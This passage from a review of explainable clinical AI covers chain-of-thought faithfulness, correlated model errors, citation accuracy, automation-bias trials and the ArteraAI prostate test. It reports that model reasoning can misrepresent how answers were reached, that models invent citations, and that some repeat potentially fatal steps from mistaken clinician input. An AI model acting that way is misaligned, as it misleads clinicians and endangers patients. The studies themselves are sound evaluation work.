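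These percentages depend on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. Two ways of classifying the same outputs gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so leaving it out is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it appears.

Even when a working text leads neatly to its answer, it may not be faithful. *RFEval* (2026) altered the reasoning of several models and tested whether the rest of the output responded to the change. Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 were highly consistent when their reasoning was left unaltered, but scored only 73% and 56% for faithfulness when it was altered. The working text gives a clinician more to inspect, including facts that the model has misread, but it is generated text, not a record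 like the one MYCIN kept.

### When several models agree

A second model may recommend the same treatment as the first but cite different reasons, so their agreement doesn't confirm the first model's reasons. Across the 15 possible pairs of models in the study by Bolla and colleagues, the two models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. The second figure is the number of concepts both models cited divided by the number of different concepts cited by either. Two lists of five concepts with one in common would score one in nine, or 11%.

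Bolla and colleagues take the low overlap between different models' lists as a sign that models reach the same answer for different reasons. But each model's own lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% on average from run to run, about as much as lists from two different models. Differences in wording may explain part of this, if "cardiac anomalies" and "overriding great vessel" count as separate concepts. The low overlap is better evidence that the lists are unstable than that the models reason differently.

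The stronger argument against relying on agreement between models is that they make the same mistakes. Two models might each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated and spread evenly over the four wrong options, both will choose the right option in 64% of cases and the same wrong option in only 1%, so they will be right more than 98% of the time when they agree. If they always make identical errors, they will agree on every question but be right only 80% of the time, so asking the second model adds no information.

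Real models share some of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that this was more common among accurate models. On one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has disclosed a link between them. Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that grade other models' answers and found that errors were about as closely related across companies as within one. In a smaller comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that shared mistakes tended to be ones each model made consistently.

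Agreement between models still has some value, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows mathematically that it becomes more informative as the models' errors become less alike. The paper also shows that on some share of questions every model chooses the same wrong answer, which sets a minimum error rate that counting votes cannot detect. In cancer care, an outdated standard is a plausible source of such errors. If several models learned from texts written before the ATOMIC trial, they could all recommend chemotherapy alone for a mismatch repair-deficient colon cancer. Disagreement between models is a good reason to look more closely, but a recommendation still needs checking when they agree.

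### References to sources that do not exist

Citations offer a different kind of check, because a clinician can open the source. The source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support it only for patients unlike the one being treated.

Language models invent references mostly when they write them from memory. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave for 70 orthopaedic recommendations. The model had invented 7.1% of the references, and only 49.3% had no errors. The most common error was a wrong PubMed number, which a clinician would use to look up the article. *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature* (2026) reports that telling models to double-check their references did not seem to help.

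A retrieval-based assistant searches a collection of articles or guidelines, then gives the model the passages it found. This greatly reduces invented references as long as the model cites only those passages. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 each received 16 passages per question but could still add references from memory. Reviewers could not confirm 13.3% of the references GPT-4o added from memory and 77.2% of those Llama-3.1 added. GPT-4o took most of its references from the passages, so the unconfirmed ones made up only about 1% of its total, compared with about 29% for Llama-3.1.

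OpenEvidence, a medical assistant that many US doctors use, has done well in tests for invented citations. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested models on questions about surgery for a birth defect of the penis, and reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations. In contrast, 33% of DeepSeek's citations and 15% of ChatGPT-4o's were invented. With only 47 citations checked, OpenEvidence's true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, but *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* also found that it was the only chat tool of those compared that returned no invented articles.

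### Real sources that do not support the claim

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer assistant built from GPT-4, about 6,800 medical documents, and tools for searching the literature and analysing scans and tumour samples. Four experts assessed its answers for 20 invented patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system. Of its 257 references, 194 (75.5%) were correct, 59 (23.0%) did not match the statement they accompanied and 4 were wrong. Yet the experts judged 91.0% of the assistant's answers correct. A mismatched reference therefore does not prove that the advice is bad, but it is a reason to look for better evidence.

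Such mismatches are easier to notice when an assistant quotes the sentence it relies on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked them to support each claim with an exact quotation. For 11 of the models, more than 90% of claims came with a genuine quotation. But depending on the model, the quotations fully supported only between 33.8% (Kimi K3) and 79.0% (GPT-5-mini) of the claims they accompanied. With Claude Opus 5, 98.0% of claims had a genuine quotation, but only 37.1% of all claims had full support.

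A claim has "full support" only if the quotation covers every part of it. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended advising a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the dose and purpose but did not mention the 12th week. The claim may well have been correct, and the supporting text was often close by. When another model searched the guideline sections Claude had received, the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Explicitly asking for quotations that cover every part of a claim also improved most models' results.

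The paper's counts for all 14 models add up to 7,049 claims with a genuine quotation. The quotation fully supported 55% of them. In 39%, the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. In another 4%, the claim was stronger than the quotation, for example with "must" in place of "should". A language model made these judgements, but two of the researchers checked a sample of 70 and mostly agreed with it.

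A quotation could support giving oxaliplatin after surgery while the model's claim adds that treatment should last six months. That added detail may be what matters to an oncologist, because the length of treatment affects the risk of lasting nerve damage. When the quotation is genuine, it is easy to overlook that nothing supports the six months. Citations can also persuade clinicians when the advice is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that apparent support from citations accompanied both good and bad changes in physicians' decisions.

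Doctors' preferences are a poor substitute for checking citations. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenEvidence did best on every measure, with its largest lead in source quality, where its wins exceeded its losses by 39 percentage points. But in the main analysis the physicians saw the answers without their citations. A smaller group that saw the citations gave similar ratings. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers for verifiability agreed little more than chance would predict. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions from its own platform and sent out the surveys. The study doesn't show how often the sources supported the answers.

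### Sources that are right for other patients

A source can fully support a claim but not apply to the patient. For example, Watson for Oncology cited a study of patients with cancer in their lymph nodes to support giving a taxane to patients without it. In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, about 1.6% of the claims with a genuine quotation extended a recommendation to a wider group of patients than the quotation covered.

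The rate in practice is probably higher. Zhang and colleagues generated their questions from the guidelines, so a suitable passage always existed, and the model that judged the answers compared each claim with its quotation, not with a patient's full record. An assistant could cite a real trial of capecitabine and oxaliplatin in stage III colon cancer and describe it correctly, so comparing the claim with the source would reveal no problem. The oncologist would notice the mistake only if they knew that the patient's tumour was mismatch repair deficient and that a newer trial had tested a better treatment for such tumours.

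Sources also go out of date, and guidelines differ between countries. *AI Agents for Multimodal Oncology Diagnosis* recommends that cancer assistants store the date, country and version of each guideline, and name the version in the answer. An oncologist could then see at once if the advice came from a guideline older than the latest approval.

Advice can be unsafe even when a model follows its source perfectly. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced the treatments in medical evidence with other things, including toxic substances. The models still mostly gave the answer that the altered evidence supported, when they should have flagged it as doubtful.

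### What a real citation lets a clinician check

A citation may be correct even though the cited document played no part in producing the advice. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that can already name Berlin as the capital of Germany and then finds a document that confirms it. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were of this kind. Watson's supporting articles also played no part in producing its advice.

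A citation that does not reflect how the model reached its recommendation is less serious for a clinician than an unfaithful explanation, because the clinician can judge the source on its own. Suppose a model recommends adding atezolizumab to chemotherapy for a patient with colon cancer and cites the ATOMIC trial. The oncologist can read the report to confirm that the trial enrolled patients with stage III, mismatch repair deficient tumours, then check the pathology report to see whether this patient has one. The oncologist can also read how much the combination reduced recurrence and how often it caused severe side effects. These checks work whether the model used the trial report, relied on a summary from its training data or added the citation afterwards.

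The oncologist still could not tell from the trial report whether the model had used the rest of the patient's record, such as the DPYD result or any autoimmune disease that could make immunotherapy dangerous. The report also would not show which other studies the model had found and left out.

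## Whether explanations help clinicians notice wrong advice

Even a faithful explanation protects a patient only if the clinician uses it to catch a mistake. In a survey of 204 oncologists, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 84.8% said that oncologists need to be able to explain the AI models that support clinical decisions. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by giving clinicians good and bad advice, with and without explanations, and recording their decisions. The participants were mostly intensive-care doctors, radiologists and general physicians, so oncologists might behave differently.

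### How feature attribution divides up a prediction

Language models generate explanations in sentences. For prediction models, the most common type of explanation is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. A popular version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model estimates the risk that colon cancer will return within three years. It uses three inputs: whether many lymph nodes contain cancer, whether the tumour has grown through the bowel wall, and whether the blood has a high level of CEA, a protein that many bowel tumours release. The average prediction is 20%, but the model predicts 50% for a patient with all three findings. Shapley values divide the extra 30 percentage points among the findings.

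The calculation needs a prediction for every combination of known inputs. For an unknown input, the software typically averages over the values that other patients had. In this invented example, the model predicts 30% from the lymph nodes alone, 26% from the bowel wall alone and 24% from CEA alone. It predicts 44% from nodes and wall, 36% from nodes and CEA, and 30% from wall and CEA. The software then introduces the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and records how many percentage points each one adds.

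| Order in which the model learns the inputs | Nodes add | Wall adds | CEA adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, wall, CEA | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Nodes, CEA, wall | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Wall, nodes, CEA | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Wall, CEA, nodes | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| CEA, nodes, wall | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| CEA, wall, nodes | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The three averages add up to exactly 30, which is the method's main attraction, but they don't show how the inputs interact. Growth through the bowel wall adds 10 points on average, but in any one case it adds either 14, if the model already has the lymph node information, or 6, if it doesn't.

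The shares also do not identify causes. CEA accounts for 5 points because a high level often means that some tumour remains, so a drug that only removed the protein from the blood would not make recurrence less likely. The shares cannot show whether the prediction is right, because they add up just as neatly when the model is badly trained or lacks important information. If the model never received the patient's mismatch repair status, for example, that status gets no share, and the other three shares still add up to 30.

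Attribution can expose some mistakes. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that clinicians could check individual predictions for patterns that suggest an error, such as an unusual combination of values in a patient unlike those in the model's training data. If most of a high risk score came from one laboratory result, for example, a doctor might recheck that result and find a misplaced decimal point.

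### Two errors behind one average

Clinicians can err by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, leads to the first error, and the FDA is concerned about it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

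Clinicians also often reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis.

Average accuracy combines the two errors, so it can improve while one of them gets worse. The invented figures below are for 100 patients and software that gives the right advice for 90 of them.

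| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the advice is right (90 patients) | 72 | 81 |
| Correct decisions when the advice is wrong (10 patients) | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions overall (100 patients) | 78 | 84 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 4 | 7 |

Explanations raise clinicians' accuracy from 78% to 84%, but clinicians also follow nearly twice as many wrong recommendations. At these rates, explanations raise average accuracy only if the software is right more than 75% of the time. If it were right for half the patients, explanations would lower accuracy from 70% to 60%. A tool that performs well on ordinary cases could therefore pass a trial but do harm in a clinic that sees mostly difficult ones.

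The two errors also differ in how much harm they can cause. An oncologist who rejects a good regimen may choose another acceptable one, but following a recommendation for capecitabine could kill a patient with complete DPD deficiency.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the benefit, which came entirely from correct advice, as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

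### Doses from the AI Clinician

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suits such experiments because doctors disagree widely about how to treat it. The AI Clinician is a reinforcement-learning system that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. The system divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 groups with similar measurements, and suggests the doses it learned for that group.

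In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested how the AI Clinician influenced 86 intensive-care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 12 patients from a pool of 24. For some patients, the doctor saw only the medical data. For others, the screen also showed the doses that colleagues had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each addition changed the prescriptions.

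The AI's recommended doses shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, up or down, without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with and without an explanation. The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average, and their ratings did not predict whether they followed the explained advice.

The experiment measured how much the recommendations shifted doctors' doses, not whether the doses were correct, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients. Explanations could have made doctors follow good recommendations more closely and bad ones less closely without changing the average shift. The result therefore doesn't rule out that explanations help doctors detect errors.

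The explanation was also weak. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of their group. This showed the doctor why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why it recommended a particular dose for the group. Some doctors said the listed measurements made no physiological sense.

### Deliberately biased models

A study can test directly whether clinicians notice wrong advice if the correct answers are known. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two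 patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model, and the other three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
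| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. Explanations appear to have recovered 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost to biased predictions, but the plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A useful effect is therefore possible, although even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the loss caused by the bias.

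According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the image explanations did show that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To recognize this, a clinician would have had to notice that the highlighted area lay over bone, work out what the model was measuring there, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Few would have been looking for this, since nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, Healthcare Dive reports.

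### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

Written reasons may be easier to check than highlighting on an X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI advice. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4, now an old model. One saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

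Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 improved radiologists' accuracy the most, by 12.2 percentage points over working without GPT-4 and by 7.2 points over seeing its diagnosis without an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but their breakdown of the results gives little support for this.

| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
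|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list (first choice) | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. They followed its right diagnoses somewhat more often, but GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's correctness to separate these effects, reasoning still had an advantage. They also compared only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, and there reasoning had no significant advantage. However, that comparison left out many of the cases in which the advice could have made a difference.

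The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered little. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it in 94.0% of cases with a faulty explanation and 90.8% with a sound one. These percentages come from only a few cases (GPT-4 made four wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning), so small differences between them aren't meaningful. Still, radiologists who were checking the reasoning carefully should have been more hesitant to accept the diagnosis when the reasoning was faulty.

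### Experience and distrust as protection

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice, as it did in the mammogram study. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation of breast imaging, doctors with more training were much less prone to automation bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that in dermatology, a language model's explanations increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

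Distrusting the software does not reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, most of them nurses, gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings but still accepted half of them. Wrong advice can also affect how doctors judge a treatment's effect. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classed as highly sensitive to it, and then judged the drug to be more effective in those patients. The physicians' attitudes towards AI made no difference to either result.

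### Whether better explanations would work

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanations can make errors harder to detect and that verifying the output is more reliable. As evidence, it cites Jabbour and colleagues' finding that clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points when they saw biased predictions with explanations. But accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations, which weakens the argument. The study found that explanations failed to solve the problem, but it did not find that they made it worse.

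On present evidence, explanations mainly make clinicians more willing to accept advice. This helps when the advice is right, but it can't be relied on to stop a wrong recommendation. Defenders of explanations reply that researchers have tested poor ones. This is a fair objection to the AI Clinician experiment, and Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might work better than images. But the radiology trial used text, and radiologists still followed wrong diagnoses about as often as before.

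Another proposal is to show several options so that the clinician has to compare them. The ranked list had the opposite effect in the radiology trial, where radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong first choice in at least 63% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth option.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on treatment. In the study, 228 US critical-care doctors received difficult sepsis cases and advice from a model that compares death rates among similar past patients under different treatments. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance. The table shows how often doctors chose one of the top-rated treatments, and how often they would have done so if they had always followed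 the advice.

| Advice | Doctors' actual choices | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, but a single recommendation did significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Doctors who saw a poor recommendation often chose a similar plan, such as the suggested amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan, and these adjusted plans were often good. When the list of options to avoid warned against a good treatment, the share of doctors choosing that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

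The formats differed in which treatments the doctor saw. A contrastive explanation would also give the doctor the reason one treatment suits this patient better than another, but such explanations remain largely untested in these trials.

There is more evidence for showing clinicians how reliable the advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light summarising how three other language models rated the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

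The trial cannot show which of the two cues helped, and the 7.6 points cover cases with both right and wrong advice. The traffic light would fail if all three models made the same error. But some warning seems necessary even for trained users. In an earlier trial summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received flawed suggestions still scored significantly lower.

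Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports that oncology specialists found 47.8% of the errors planted in simulated discharge summaries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8%. These were errors in documents, such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen, so the result may not apply to errors of judgement in a treatment recommendation.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

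A clinician who has already chosen a treatment can compare it with the software's recommendation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors treated a mannequin in a simulated ward. They chose doses to treat sepsis, saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system, and then decided again. The researchers also asked whether the doctors would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

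The doctors would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and let about 13 through. They would also have stopped 29% of the 152 safe ones, or about 44. Stopping a safe dose is not always a mistake, since a doctor may have a better one in mind.

These doctors did far better than the radiologists in the mammogram study, but the unsafe doses were extreme. An outdated but plausible cancer regimen would be harder to catch. Every doctor decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the study cannot show whether deciding first made the difference. The screen also displayed four kinds of explanation. Eye-tracking of 19 doctors showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but spent no more attention on the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with their own judgement.

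*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders by having 70 doctors diagnose cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who decided first scored 82%, and doctors using conventional resources alone scored 75%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who decided first.

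This result counts against deciding before seeing the software's advice, but only when the software is usually right. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors it assisted, so relying on it more was a good strategy. The trial did not include planted errors to test which order protected better against them.

The transcripts also showed that the AI's second opinion partly repeated the doctor's own. Doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them, and in only 3% when it had not.

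In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of language models mistaken clinician assessments of 61 published cases. With these assessments, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Experts considered some of the steps proposed in the assessments potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those steps, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%.

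An oncologist can avoid this by writing down a treatment choice before consulting the software and leaving it out of the prompt. If the choice is already in the notes, stating clearly that it is uncertain may help. Lopez and colleagues found that this restored much of the accuracy that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost because of mistaken assessments.

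## The ArteraAI prostate test and the case for judging a tool by outcomes

If explanations do not reliably help them notice wrong advice, clinicians could instead judge a tool by its results in patients. The ArteraAI Prostate Test, made by the California company Artera, gives almost no reasons for its output, but researchers have compared that output with what happened over about 15 years to men in a randomised trial.

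The test is for men whose prostate cancer has not spread. Many of them have radiotherapy, and some also take hormone therapy, which blocks the testosterone that most prostate cancers need to grow. *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023) lists side effects of hormone therapy that include hot flushes, loss of libido and muscle, weaker bones, and possible damage to the heart and brain. Most men never develop metastases after radiotherapy alone, so many who also take hormone therapy gain nothing from it.

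Artera's software analyses digital images of biopsy slides together with clinical data. Its report gives a man's risk of metastasis within ten years and indicates whether hormone therapy is likely to help him.

### Prognostic and predictive markers

A prognostic marker identifies patients who will do badly, while a predictive marker identifies those who will gain from a particular treatment. The invented figures below give the share of men whose cancer spreads within ten years.

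| | Radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Risk ratio | Men spared per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A positive | 30% | 15% | 0.5 | 15 |
| Marker A negative | 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 5 |
| Marker B positive | 20% | 5% | 0.25 | 15 |
| Marker B negative | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 0 |

Marker A is prognostic. Men who test positive have three times the risk of the others, but hormone therapy halves the risk in both groups. The marker is still useful for choosing treatment, because halving a high risk protects more men than halving a low one, but neither test result is evidence that hormone therapy fails. Marker B identifies the men whom hormone therapy helps, although it can't be used to predict how a man will do on radiotherapy alone.

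To show that a marker is predictive, researchers test for a treatment-by-marker interaction, which compares the treatment's effect in the two groups:

interaction = risk ratio in positive men / risk ratio in negative men

For marker A this is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the drugs work equally well in relative terms. For marker B it is 0.25 / 1.0 = 0.25.

A statistically significant benefit in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the treatment works better in the first. Suppose metastases fall from 60 to 30 per 1,000 men in a large group, and from 12 to 6 per 200 men in a small one. The treatment halves the risk in both, but only the first result is statistically significant. Someone who compared only statistical significance would wrongly conclude that the treatment works only in the large group.

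The data should also come from a trial that assigned the treatment at random, because in ordinary hospital records the drugs can look useless if doctors gave them mostly to the men at highest risk. If doctors did this only among marker-negative men, a marker with no predictive value would appear to identify the men who benefit.

### How Spratt and colleagues tested the model

Spratt and colleagues had usable slides from 5,727 men in five trials. Software cut the slide images from four of the trials into more than 2.5 million small squares and learned to recognise recurring patterns in the tissue, without data on the men's outcomes. The researchers then trained a model on these patterns and clinical data from 2,024 men in two of the trials to score how much hormone therapy would reduce each man's risk of metastasis.

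Every man in one of those two trials received hormone therapy, and nobody in the other did. The model could have learned differences between the trials instead of the effect of the therapy, so the researchers could not tell from the training data alone whether it worked. They set a cutoff that classed roughly the top third of scores as positive, locked the model, and applied it to the fifth trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or radiotherapy with four months of hormone therapy.

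| RTOG 9408 | Men | Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | Metastasis within 15 years, with hormone therapy | Hazard ratio (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men with slides | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.64 (0.45 to 0.90) |
| Positive result | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.63) |
| Negative result | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly metastases occur with and without the treatment, and 1 means no difference. Dividing the hazard ratio of 0.34 by the hazard ratio of 0.92 gives an interaction of about 0.37. The p-value for interaction was 0.01, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about once in 100 such trials if the drugs worked equally well in both groups. Deaths from prostate cancer followed the same pattern, falling with hormone therapy from 12.7% to 2.6% in positive men and from 6.5% to 5.3% in negative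 men.

This is better evidence than Watson's concordance figures because the test was judged by what happened to the patients rather than by what a group of doctors would have chosen.

The reasons for an individual result remain mostly hidden. Tissue features, which include the pathologist's grade as well as the image patterns, account for more than 86% of the model's prediction, but this figure does not show which patterns matter. An oncologist also cannot guess the result from the patient's record, because blood levels of the marker PSA, tumour stage and NCCN risk group were similar in men who tested positive and men who tested negative.

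### What the trial leaves uncertain

Spratt and colleagues conclude that most of the intermediate-risk men did not benefit from hormone therapy. The data support a weaker claim, because the plausible range for the hazard ratio in men with a negative result extends down to 0.59, which would be a slightly larger benefit than the average for the whole trial. Hormone therapy might have prevented metastasis in as many as 3.7 of every 100 of these men. The evidence for men with a positive result also rests on few metastases. If the trial split these men evenly between the two treatments, about 39 developed metastases on radiotherapy alone and 11 with hormone therapy.

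The model did not identify men who would live longer because of the drugs (p = 0.23 for the interaction with overall survival). Spratt and colleagues reply that 78% of the deaths were from other causes, which would hide an effect on the cancer. That is a good reason to train the model on metastasis. But the median age in the trial was 71, and a man of that age may care more about whether months of side effects will lengthen his life than about whether they will prevent metastasis.

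RTOG 9408 recruited patients between 1994 and 2001. Radiotherapy doses have since risen, so hormone therapy may now add less benefit, and doctors have better scans for finding cancer that has spread. About a third of the men had disease then classed as low-risk, although Spratt and colleagues consider them closer to today's intermediate-risk patients because pathologists now grade prostate cancer differently.

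Artera also had a large part in the study. The paper describes the two statisticians who ran the validation as independent, but its list of affiliations appears to place both at the company. The locked model and randomised data limit how much anyone could have influenced the result, but replication by an outside group would be more convincing.

### Later validations and the FDA authorisation

*Personalizing Androgen Deprivation Therapy in Patients With High-risk Localized Prostate Cancer* (Armstrong, 2023) describes another Artera model, for men with high-risk cancer, who often take hormone therapy for two years or more. In a trial that compared 28 months of hormone therapy with 4 months, the model identified 34% of the high-risk men as patients who might do as well on the shorter course. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* covers a validation of an Artera model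 in 318 men from another randomised trial, where higher scores were associated with more metastases and more deaths from prostate cancer. The researchers pooled that trial's two treatment groups, so the result supports the score as a prognostic marker but doesn't show who benefits from treatment.

The NCCN guidelines endorsed the test in 2024 for both prognostic and predictive use, according to *Optimizing clinical risk stratification of localized prostate cancer*. The same review reports that the prognostic model improved on the NCCN risk groups by 0.02 to 0.14 in AUC, depending on the outcome. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a man whose cancer spreads than to one whose cancer does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* (2026) describes such models as promising but not fully ready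 for use, partly because most of the evidence comes from reanalyzing old trials. Men with stored slides may differ from men without them, and laboratories vary in how they prepare and scan tissue.

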